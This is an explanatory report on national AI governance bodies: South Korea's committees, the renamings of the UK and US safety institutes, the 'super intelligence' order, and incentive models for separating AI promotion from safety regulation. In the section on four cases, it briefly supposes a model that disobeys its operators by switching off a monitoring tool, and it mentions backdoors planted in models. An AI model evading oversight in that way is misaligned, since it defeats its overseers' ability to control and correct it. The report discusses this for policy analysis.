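# How national governments organise AI safety and trust work: subcommittees, institutes and their mandates

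## National AI bodies and the place of safety work in them

A national AI body is a council, committee or office at the centre of government that sets or coordinates a country's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). A president or prime minister often chairs it, and its members are ministers and sometimes outside experts. Most of these bodies exist chiefly to promote AI by increasing investment, research, adoption and exports. Governments also need people to deal with the harm AI can do, from faked videos of real people to models that could help someone build a biological weapon. They may give that work to a subcommittee of the national body, an advisory group beside it, a laboratory that tests AI models, or a ministry that can fine companies. A body's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a law, decree, order, charter or ministerial statement gives it, and two bodies with nearly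 the same name can have very different mandates.

### Why governments created central bodies

AI policy involves many ministries, because hospitals, banks, schools and armies all use the technology and the minister responsible for one of them has no say over the others. The Government of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) placed an AI Strategic Headquarters under the cabinet to draft a national plan and coordinate policy, with the prime minister as chair and every other minister as a deputy or member. The act's basic principles list the risks of crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as reasons for transparency, but the headquarters' stated purpose is to advance research and use.

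Governments also openly cite rivalry with other countries as a motive. South Korea's presidential office presented the launch of the National AI Committee in September 2024 as a step towards becoming one of the world's top three AI countries. President Yoon Suk Yeol held the first meeting, with an agenda of national strategy, private investment and the conversion of industry to AI. In Singapore, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong pointed to the "remarkable speed" of progress when he announced a National AI Council in February 2026, according to w.media's *Singapore to set up National AI Council to steer AI adoption* (2026). Wong chairs the council, whose members include the ministers for health, manpower and digital development (Mothership, 2026). Its main job is to direct AI "missions" in manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare.

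Some governments have no such council. According to the OECD's *Tracking Europe's progress on AI*, 24 of the 27 EU member states have adopted an AI strategy. Some of them run it through a dedicated agency or an inter-ministerial body, while others leave it to an economy or digital ministry.

South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee shows what a central body does in an ordinary year. It replaced the first committee in September 2025, and the news site DigitalToday reported on its work up to May 2026. After about 100 meetings and 559 public comments, the committee adopted a national action plan with 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations. It published a single account of the government's AI spending, which came to 9.9 trillion won across 741 projects in 41 ministries. It also settled disputes, including one between the science and culture ministries over whether developers may train AI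 on copyrighted works. A meeting of ministers on the issue agreed on four tasks in February 2026. In April the committee agreed with two ministries to restrict attachments in hwp, a Korean word-processing format, on government systems.

Over those months the full committee met twice, while its subcommittees held about 300 meetings. A subject without its own subcommittee is therefore likely to reach the full committee, if at all, through people whose main concern is something else.

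### The forms safety work takes

A subcommittee is a standing part of a council or committee, with its own chair, members and subject, that prepares matters for the full body. In the United States, the *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section of the U.S. Code requires the chair of that committee (NAIAC) to set up a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, whose subjects include bias and the legal limits on police use. Only Congress can remove this requirement. South Korea's AI Basic Act, the general AI law in force since January 2026, allows the national committee to form subcommittees but does not require it to, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank critical of much technology regulation. The first Korean committee had a Safety and Trust subcommittee, and Asia Business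 Daily reported that a presidential official told reporters to expect it to focus mainly on deepfakes and fake news.

A working group or task force takes on one subject or works for a limited time, so governments can easily create and end one. Canada announced an AI Strategy Task Force in September 2025, published the strategy in June 2026, and then declared the task force's mandate complete, according to the advisory bodies page of ISED, the industry ministry. Members of a US task force on shared research computing held their seats, by law, "for the life of the Task Force". Emergencies can also lead to such groups. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean data centre stopped 709 government systems, and full recovery took 95 days. The president told the National AI Strategy Committee to redesign the state's information management. The resulting paper, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026),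 sets out directions for government AI infrastructure and includes the proposals of a task force on that one subject.

An AI safety institute employs researchers to test AI models and study their risks, but it normally cannot issue binding orders. The best known are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both were called AI Safety Institutes until 2025, when the UK renamed its institute in February and the US in June. Some countries house the institute in one ministry, while others share it between several.

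A regulator holds legal power over companies or other bodies outside government. Few countries have created a new one for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers governments outside the United States and China, including the European Union. Its sample contains 144 bodies that help govern general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The largest group was 53 ministries and departments, followed by 33 regulators of particular sectors such as finance, 21 advisory bodies and 15 data protection authorities. Only nine were dedicated AI regulators. Nearly four in five of the 144 existed before they took on AI, so a country can have substantial AI oversight without any body that has "AI" in its name.

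### Advising, deciding and enforcing

These forms describe only how a body is structured. Its name is a poor guide to what it can require others to do, since a "council" may have real authority in one country and only give advice in another.

NAIAC is purely advisory. The section of the statute that governs it lists thirteen subjects on which it advises the president and the office that coordinates federal AI policy. Most concern competitiveness, research, the workforce and the management of federal programmes, but one is whether the government adequately addresses "ethical, legal, safety, security, and other appropriate societal issues". The committee must report at least once every three years, and the section does not require the president to reply.

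South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee makes decisions as well as deliberating. At its second plenary, in February 2026, it approved five agenda items, Lee reported in DigitalToday's *South Korea finalises AI action plan to advance into global top three*. Under Article 8 of the AI Basic Act, when the committee recommends changing a law or system, the ministry concerned must draw up a plan to carry out the change. ITIF objected that this makes the committee a "de facto master regulator", able to dictate rules for medicine or finance without the relevant ministries' expertise, and wanted parliament to remove the power. The worry about expertise is reasonable, but the label seems too strong because Article 8 binds ministries and gives the committee no direct power over companies.

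South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT can demand data from AI businesses and inspect them under Article 40 of the same act, which also sets fines for firms that fail to disclose their use of AI, appoint a domestic representative or comply with corrective orders. Schwab and colleagues counted 31 bodies created specifically for AI and found only four with enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that has so far only been proposed in a bill. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions had a safety institute or equivalent, but governments had set these up "to measure and to advise".

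A government body's legal powers do not always predict whether people follow its guidance. Ministry guidance in Japan creates no legal duty, yet a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that recipients take it to mean "obey", because ignoring it could affect the government's purchasing decisions. A bank in the Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. In both cases, recipients have reason to follow the advice because the adviser controls something else they need. A new safety institute that cannot withdraw licences or award contracts lacks that advantage.

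### Seven questions about a mandate

Governments appear to find it easier to set up an AI safety body than to carry out its work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the systems that run on them. The countries had made the most progress on institutions and organisation. They were weaker on technical evaluation, compliance checks and accountability, and fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relied on public information up to August 2026, so it may underrate governments that keep their work confidential. Even so, an observer can learn rather little from the existence of a safety body, and more from asking seven questions about its mandate.

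A national AI body is about as hard to abolish as it was to create, and that depends on its legal basis. South Korea replaced its first AI committee by a presidential decree that repealed the old committee's rules and took effect on promulgation, on 4 September 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee*). The new committee has had a statutory basis since January 2026, so abolishing it would now take a vote in parliament. UK AISI has no statutory basis. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical review of AI governance schemes, points out that the institute was renamed within 15 months of its founding and that the change in its scope was a political decision rather than a technical one.

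It matters whom the body reports to, because a minister can set aside a report that no one else receives. NAIAC's reports must by statute go to the president and to ten committees of Congress, some of which the president's opponents may control. Gulf Today's *Sheikh Mohammed renames council to focus on AI driven government transformation* (2026) describes a ministerial council in the United Arab Emirates that studies ministries' policies and draft laws and submits recommendations to the cabinet. The reporting line also shows whether the people who check AI answer to the people who promote it. Sometimes the same people do both. Hungary's AI council has a "dual mandate" to help apply the EU's AI regulation and to help shape the national AI strategy, according to *The Hungarian Artificial Intelligence Council adopts a closing declaration*, from the country's media authority, NMHH.

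A national AI body that relies on developers' goodwill can study only the models and information they choose to share. Japan's headquarters may request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It may only ask others, including AI companies, for cooperation, and only where it finds a particular need. Officials who lack their own access depend on what developers report about themselves. Schwab and colleagues found that self-assessment was the most common kind of evaluation in eleven of the seventeen jurisdictions with any evaluation rules.

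Advice also differs in whether anyone must respond to it. A duty to reply, even with a refusal, makes an official give reasons that others can examine later. Without that duty, officials can ignore the advice without consequence. South Korea's Article 8 goes further and requires a plan. Such duties are unusual. Of the 181 recommendations that Schwab and colleagues found in official AI documents, only 32 came from a body with "comply or explain" enforcement powers, under which the recipient must either follow the advice or justify departing from it.

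A technical institute that cannot order a company to fix a dangerous model can still warn the public, the press and the company's customers if it is free to publish its findings. Qiao and colleagues noted that UK AISI published its first report on trends in frontier AI in December 2025, drawing on its evaluations of more than 30 systems. A duty to publish is stronger than a permission because the body cannot choose to withhold bad news. Japan's prime minister must make the national AI plan public without delay once the cabinet has approved it, but that duty does not extend to reporting how well the plan worked. The OECD found that only a minority of EU states publish evaluations of their AI strategies.

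Safety work also depends on money and staff. Part-time members can read reports and question witnesses, but testing a large model takes computers and full-time specialists. NAIAC's statute allows its outside members travel expenses but no salary. Israel gave its national AI council 120 million shekels, about 36 million dollars, for 2025 and 2026, according to Xinhua's *Israel launches national AI council to boost innovation, security* (2025). A separate budget line makes a cut visible, but fewer than half of EU states have one for their AI strategies. South Korea's committee reviews the 9.9 trillion won it disclosed, but the money belongs to the ministries.

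Finally, it matters who appoints and removes the head. An official whom a minister can dismiss at will has a reason to soften unwelcome findings. If the head of government also heads the body, its work can stop for reasons unrelated to AI. South Korea's first committee was paralysed during the martial law and impeachment crises that followed its launch, as Asia Business Daily reported. Its successor had a smaller disruption in 2026, when a vice chair resigned to stand in a June by-election. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, filled in for the vice chair, according to a 2026 report in Asia Business Daily. The committee's duties include checking how well ministries carry out their AI policies, so Bae was helping to lead checks that covered his own ministry. A new standing vice chair, Ha Jung-woo, took office only at the end of August, as Financial News' *Rapid policy decisions, active coordination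 on key issues* (2026) reported.

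## What "safety", "trust" and "security" mean in a mandate

A body can work only on the harms its mandate covers, and governments describe those harms mostly with the words "safety", "security" and "trust". They often use all three together, as in President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on the *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Donald Trump later revoked. A government can use all three words in such a phrase, but it has to choose between them when it names an institute or decides which team will deal with a problem.

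### What each word covers

Safety concerns harm from an AI system's own behaviour or failure, even if nobody intends it. A model may recommend the wrong dose of a drug, or software that balances an electricity grid may fail on an unusually cold day. Peter Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary, warned in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks may come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

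Security concerns people who mean harm and, by extension, national defence. An attacker may tamper with an AI system, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. An attacker may also use a system that works as intended to break into computers or plan a chemical attack. The UK government also counts crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse as security matters, so the interior ministry is involved in the work alongside the intelligence agencies.

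Trust concerns whether people can rely on a system and whether it respects their rights, including privacy, fair treatment and the chance to learn how it reached a decision. A system can be safe and secure and still fail on trust. For example, a benefits office could use fraud-detection software that rarely makes errors and has never been hacked, but give the people flagged by the software no reason and no way to appeal.

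When promoting AI, governments also use "trust" to mean the public confidence that leads people to buy and use it. UK AISI opened a £5 million research fund in March 2025 to "ramp up public trust and adoption", according to the headline of the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, said the research would help by "removing barriers to adoption". Another UK government press release, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, treats trust as something to sell and describes plans to "corner a new AI trust industry".

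A mandate to "build trust" can mean protecting people or winning their confidence. The same work often serves both aims, since few people will adopt a tool that has harmed them. But the aims conflict when a system does badly in a test. An official who wants to know whether the system deserves trust will want the result published, while one whose success depends on adoption has a reason to keep it quiet.

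### Four cases

Suppose someone circulates a faked video of a politician taking a bribe. Trust fits this case best, because the video violates the politician's rights and leaves voters unsure what to believe. At the launch of South Korea's first AI committee, President Yoon similarly described deepfakes as human rights violations that threaten liberal democracy, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea. Safety in the strict sense hardly applies, because the software did what its user asked. An election commission or media regulator would normally handle the case. If a foreign state made the video, it would also be a security matter and would involve an intelligence service. The classification can also depend on what the fake shows. The UK government treats AI-made images of child sexual abuse as a matter for its security institute and the Home Office, the interior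 ministry.

A hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men is a trust problem, and an equality, labour or data protection authority would deal with it, often under laws older than the tool. It could also count as a safety problem, since the tool's own behaviour causes the harm. The UK once treated bias as a safety problem. When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, its remit ran from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

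In the United States, officials disagree about what bias is. *Preventing Woke AI*, a July 2025 White House order, directs federal agencies not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". It gives the example of a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for other races. The order covers software the government buys, so it gives the officials who apply it no say over a private employer's hiring tool.

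A model that finds exploitable flaws in software falls under security, because it works as intended and the outcome depends on whether defenders or attackers use it first. A national cyber agency, such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is the obvious body to handle this, with a technical institute to measure how capable the models are and how fast the ability spreads. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, roughly matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defence officials also have a role. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set 30-day deadlines for prioritising the cybersecurity of the Defense Department's systems and of national security systems, with an interagency committee responsible for the latter, according to the Congressional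 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The clearest example of a safety problem is a model that acts against its operators' instructions, for instance by switching off a monitoring tool they told it to leave alone. There may be no attacker and no victim of discrimination. This kind of problem also has the fewest officials who are obviously responsible for it. A sector regulator would step in if the model ran inside a bank or a power station, but the general problem falls to researchers at technical institutes.

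In the UK, those researchers work at an institute with "security" in its name. But in his letter, Kyle kept risks from the models themselves among the institute's concerns, and the institute's research fund supports work on human oversight of AI systems. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, called this oversight one of the "key open questions in technical AI safety".

The American position is less certain. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says CAISI's evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' AI systems. The wording would cover an American model that disobeyed its American operators only if "such as" were read broadly.

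### How the names changed

International AI summits dropped "safety" from their names before institutes did. The UK hosted an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which was followed by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and then the AI Action Summit in Paris. In Seoul, leaders representing ten countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which the UK government published. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". Under inclusivity they included the gap between people with and without access to digital technology, along with linguistic, cultural and gender diversity, so the term covered at least some questions of fair treatment. They also backed efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes.

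The leaders did not rank the three goals or suggest what to do when a safety measure slows innovation. This made the declaration easy to sign and cite. Four months later, Yoon invoked it in a speech where he also promised to reform copyright and privacy rules so that they protect core values without obstructing innovation.

The UK renamed its institute on 14 February 2025. Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, and the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out the reasons. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The government also expected the change to raise public confidence in AI and so "drive its uptake across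 the economy".

Kyle said on the day of the renaming that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) added that the new name better reflected "priorities that they have always focused on". This claim is hard to reconcile with the remit Sunak gave the institute, which named bias and misinformation. It may better describe what the staff had been doing, since Hogarth also said that they had focused on security from the start.

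The US followed on 3 June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a reform, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promising that these standards would no longer limit innovators. Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security", but the new American name contains no word for risk. CAISI kept the job of testing models for dangers to national security, but it must also oppose foreign regulation of American technology that the Commerce Department considers burdensome. The statement announcing the change does not mention bias or rights.

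### Two readings of a narrower name

Critics of the UK change thought the government was no longer paying attention to bias and social harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body on AI and data, told The Independent that attention to bias had been "explicitly cut out" of the institute's scope and that it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with it. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. This argument rests on the government's own aim of raising public confidence. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

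Others thought the new names showed where the work was heading. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, took the partnership with a defence ministry laboratory as a sign that the UK was turning to military and national security uses of frontier AI (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, 2025). Carvao (2025), in an opinion article on the US renaming, described a shift away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

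The case for a narrower name is that few people can test whether a model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and they will have less time for it if their institute also has to study hiring tools. Discrimination, by contrast, already has regulators and a body of law. Kyle came close to this argument in his letter, which cited a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security and assigned bias to other programmes in the same department. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, was similarly relaxed about the US change. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he described it as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", and thought the harder question was whether Congress would give CAISI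 enough money and authority.

Both readings of the renaming can be true, and the test is whether another body takes over the work the institute drops. Kyle's letter, which came after Birtwistle's complaint, gives only a partial answer. It names the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop remedies for bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. Neither amounts to a public laboratory that tests hiring tools already in use. The Commerce Department's statement names no other body to take on the subject, so the critics have the stronger case in the United States, at least on bias.

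The UK institute's work has also stayed somewhat broader than its new name suggests. The institute still describes its aim on its website as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial", and its staff have published a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, a subject close to the misinformation in Sunak's original remit. British politicians have not dropped the word "safety" entirely either, and the UK's AI minister titled an October 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

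### "Super intelligence" in federal usage

The United States next renamed the technology itself. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order requiring federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026), the order does not change existing regulations, contracts, grants or archives. The idea became policy within about a week. Trump first tried it out at the United Nations and then in an online poll, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super" over "superior" intelligence. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the order cites no other consultation.

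The stated reason is that today's systems "far exceed" what people had in mind when they coined the older term. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's rationale at length, which is entirely about the technology's promise for creativity, science and medicine. Trump sounded a little more cautious on 4 December, saying the technology might sometimes be "too super".

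The order defines super intelligence as what US law already calls artificial intelligence, meaning a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. This includes hiring tools and spam filters. AI developers and researchers usually use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a system that surpasses human abilities in almost every field, and most of them regard it as hypothetical. A reader who sees "SI" in a federal document could therefore mistake a general AI programme for one about extreme risk. The name of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that the government announced on 4 October 2026 to coordinate AI policy, could cause the same confusion.

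The order did not by itself add or remove any safety tasks. It cannot change statutes, so NAIAC's legal duties still concern "artificial intelligence". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to propose a definition to Congress and advise whether it should replace the statutory one. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near the level the term suggests. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the old term.

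Federal agencies have only partly replaced "AI" with "super intelligence". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated its main page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September 2026. The page now has the new term as its title, but the AI Risk Management Framework listed there keeps its name. CAISI, which is part of NIST, became CAISSI the same autumn. Giella found that half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence for science" still had "AI" in their names.

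### South Korea's ethics principles

South Korea, by contrast, put the broad vocabulary into a national text in August 2026. The science ministry's AI ethics principles rest on three values: human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* that seven principles follow from these values: human-centredness, privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. Most of these principles concern trust, and security is not listed separately.

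The principles fit some of the four cases better than others. Those relevant to the biased hiring tool cover fair treatment and information about how the system decides, particularly where it affects people's opportunities. For the disobedient model, the relevant principles are that developers should clearly define an AI system's role and let humans intervene when necessary. Little in the principles applies to the model that finds software flaws, beyond a general recommendation to manage risk in a way that suits each system's purpose.

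The National AI Strategy Committee no longer has a subcommittee with "Safety and Trust" in its name, but Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, used both words when presenting the principles. Here too, trust is partly about promoting AI use. Bae said that safety and trust become more important as adoption grows, and that success in the AI race includes putting the technology to use in industry and daily life.

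The principles are not binding, and "there are no sanctions for not following them," said Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI policy at Gachon University. Choi did not want them to become too prescriptive, because ethical questions differ between industries, and hoped that companies would write concrete codes of conduct for individual services. The government plans to provide worked examples and checklists that organisations in each sector can apply to themselves. South Korea's list of harms is wider than the UK institute's, but unlike the institute, it has no staff assigned to look for them, at least in this document.

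## Should one body both promote AI and regulate it?

The science ministry that wrote South Korea's ethics principles also promotes the country's AI industry and enforces the AI Basic Act. It therefore has a dual mandate, to promote an industry and to regulate or check its risks. Many critics consider such mandates a mistake, and proposals to move CAISI out of the Commerce Department rest on their argument. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2012) describes how policymakers acted on the same view in other industries. They blamed the mixing of roles after the financial crisis, the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the 2011 nuclear meltdown in Japan, and restructured the regulator each time.

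### The argument for separation

The argument against giving one body both jobs has three premises: promotion and safety sometimes conflict, promotion is easier to measure and brings rewards sooner, and officials put their effort where they expect a reward. If all three hold, a body with both jobs will neglect safety, even if nobody in it means to.

The goals of promoting AI and regulating it agree much of the time, since a company that stops its software from misreading hospital scans helps both patients and its own sales. But a ministry might help a company plan a large investment around a new model, and a test just before launch might then suggest that the model could help a novice break into a bank's computers. Delaying the launch would set back a project the ministry had worked for. Even if such cases are rare, the argument for separating the two roles holds as long as they account for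 much of the harm that safety work is meant to prevent.

Promoting AI produces results that are much easier to measure than those of safety work. A ministry can count new investment, data centres and jobs and announce the totals within a year, but safety work succeeds when accidents do not happen. Suppose careful oversight leaves a 1% chance of disaster each year and lax oversight leaves a 2% chance. The chance of going five years without a disaster is then about 95% under careful oversight and 90% under lax oversight, so a minister could hardly tell from the results which body allowed twice the risk.

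Officials rarely earn bonuses for results. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that they are motivated mainly by the prospect of promotion, re-election or a later job in the private sector. Career prospects work as an incentive only if the people who offer the jobs can see how well an official has done, and they cannot see a prevented accident. Tirole also explains why an official with two tasks may drop one of them altogether. If a weak official would fail at both, one success is enough to prove talent, so it makes sense to put all the effort into one task to make sure it succeeds.

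By the same reasoning, an official could just as well neglect promotion and build a name as a tough regulator. The prediction that officials will neglect safety therefore depends on promotion being the more visible task. It also depends on who the officials are. Tirole notes that staff often work to impress their own profession. At the US Federal Trade Commission, for example, lawyers stress the legal side of a case and economists the economic side. Researchers who want the respect of other safety researchers may be less tempted to pursue high investment figures.

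### The multitask model

Economists have formalised this argument. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a principal, such as an employer, who wants an agent, such as an employee, to do more than one thing. They begin with a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Tests can measure basic skills but miss things like curiosity and creative thinking. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on basic skills and less on everything else, so a fixed salary would serve students better.

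In a simple version of the model the agent has two tasks, and the principal can measure only one of them. The agent decides how much effort to put into each, at a personal cost that depends on both. The principal sees a measure of success at the first task, x, and pays a wage of αx + β. Here β is a fixed salary, and α is the strength of the incentive, or the extra pay for each extra unit of measured success. If the measure is accurate, the best incentive is:

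α = B₁ − kB₂

B₁ is the principal's benefit from a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The variable k is the effort the agent takes from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one.

If the agent had only the measured task, the principal would set α equal to B₁, the full value of success. When k is above zero, each unit of measured success reduces unmeasured work, so the principal should pay less. When kB₂ is as large as B₁, the principal should pay nothing for measured success, however accurate the measure. When k is below zero, work on one task makes the other easier, and the principal should pay more than B₁. The best incentive is also weaker when the measure is inaccurate, because agents dislike pay that depends partly on luck.

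A national AI body is measured on promotion but not on safety. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a government can protect safety either by separating the two tasks or by rewarding promotion less, for example by no longer judging a minister on investment totals. They show that a flat salary is best if the unmeasured task is essential and the employee can shift effort freely between the two. This result assumes that people do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as their employer asks, which seems true of many civil servants.

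The other remedy is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom model a principal who divides many small tasks between two equally able people, and find that one should get the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other should get the easiest to measure. The person with the easily measured tasks can then have strong incentives without neglecting work that is hard to measure, while the other has weaker incentives and somewhat less work. In government, an office that promotes AI could have investment targets while a safety office had a secure budget and no targets. Splitting the job makes sense even if the two goals don't conflict, as long as they compete for the same people's time and one is harder to measure.

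Holmstrom and Milgrom call their analysis of job design "merely a first pass". It assumes that the principal can give any two tasks to different people, though they point out that a factory worker can always trade quality for speed. It also leaves out tasks that make each other easier. The model has a single principal who knows what the work is worth, whereas ministers, legislators and voters disagree about the value of safety. A government that over-rewards promotion because voters want growth may not want to correct the distortion.

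### A numerical example

In a hypothetical example devised for this report, a body has 100 units of effort to divide between promotion and safety. The output of each task is the square root of the effort put into it, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Society values both outputs equally. The best split is therefore 50 to 50, with a total value of 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.14.

Now suppose that the body's superiors reward it three times as much for promotion as for safety. If p is the effort on promotion and s the effort on safety, the body will maximise 3√p + √s. The reward is highest when one more unit of effort would earn the same on either task, which happens when p is nine times s. The body therefore puts 90 units into promotion and 10 into safety, for a total value of 9.49 + 3.16 = 12.65.

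The government could respond by giving a safety team 40 units of effort that nobody may move to promotion. If decision-makers always follow the team's advice, the total rises to 7.75 + 6.32 = 14.07, which is almost the best possible result. But the team no longer makes the decisions, and those who do may ignore its advice.

| Arrangement | Promotion effort | Safety effort | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
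| Best possible split | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| Joint body, rewarded 3 to 1 for promotion | 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| Ring-fenced unit, all of its output takes effect | 60 | 40 | 14.07 |
| Ring-fenced unit, half of its output takes effect | 60 | 40 | 10.91 |

The ring-fenced arrangement does worse than the joint body it replaced if less than about 78% of the unit's output takes effect. At 50%, it delivers as much safety as the neglectful joint body did, but takes 30 units of effort away from promotion. Changing the unit's size lowers the 78% threshold only to about 77%.

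The break-even point depends on how skewed the rewards are and on what society values. With a reward ratio of 2 to 1, the joint body does less damage, so the unit's advice must take effect about 90% of the time to justify the change. With the original 3 to 1 ratio, 64% would be enough if society valued safety twice as highly as promotion.

The example favours the joint body by assuming that all of that body's safety work takes effect. This is plausible if the people who do the work also make the decisions, but less so if a minister can overrule them. Even so, a government that sets up a separate safety body without requiring anyone to act on its findings may get less safety than the budget suggests.

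### Nuclear power and offshore oil

The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power in the United States and ensure its safety. Through the 1960s and early 1970s, as Carrigan recounts, critics increasingly complained that its safety programmes were too weak to prevent a disaster or to limit the harm from a meltdown. In 1974, Congress split the commission into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which would oversee the industry, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which would expand nuclear power.

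This history fits the premises well, because new power stations are easier to count than meltdowns prevented. But it is weak evidence that the split made reactors safer. A historian whom Carrigan quotes credits Congress only with having "at least addressed one of the most serious long-standing complaints" against the commission. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down under the new regulator. The accident shows that separating promotion from regulation does not guarantee safety, though it does not prove that the split failed, particularly as construction of the reactor had begun under the old commission.

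The Minerals Management Service (MMS) is a better test, because Carrigan studied in detail how it worked. The Interior Department created it in 1982 and made it responsible for overseeing the safety of offshore drilling, leasing the seabed to oil companies, and collecting the money they owed the government. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig leased by BP, led to a spill of several million barrels of oil. About a month later the department announced it would break up the MMS. Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, said the MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions". A new office had taken over revenue collection by October 2010, and a year later safety and leasing went to separate bureaus.

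The case seems to fit the argument well. More drilling brought in more money, which the service could measure, and strict safety rules would have slowed the drilling. President Barack Obama complained of a "scandalously close relationship" between the oil companies and the service. Economists and political scientists use the term "capture" for the extreme form of such closeness, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates rather than the public.

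Carrigan found the explanation only partly right. Collecting revenue is unlikely to have distracted the safety inspectors, because the staff who did it worked so separately from those who oversaw drilling. Congressional oversight and budgets over the years did not support that explanation either. But leasing and safety staff worked closely together, which made it possible for development to take priority over safety. Carrigan concluded that this happened mainly because politicians and the public wanted more oil, and that conflict inside the agency mattered less.

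The service's origins also complicate the case for separation. Before 1982, the US Geological Survey and the Bureau of Land Management shared the work on offshore energy and failed to coordinate it. The department created the service to fix that, then split it up 28 years later over a different problem, which was blamed on combining the work in one body.

If Carrigan is right, officials at MMS were following rewards that came from outside the agency. A separate safety bureau that answered to the same secretary and the same Congress would have faced much the same pressure. Separation might still have helped by making the pressure visible, because the secretary would have had to overrule the bureau rather than rely on its staff to hold back.

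Two other reforms followed the same reasoning. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed all 110 people on board, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's mandate but kept the agency whole. Japan went further after the Fukushima meltdown. Its nuclear regulator had belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2012, Japan replaced that regulator with a Nuclear Regulation Authority attached to the environment ministry.

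### What a comparison of 144 agencies found

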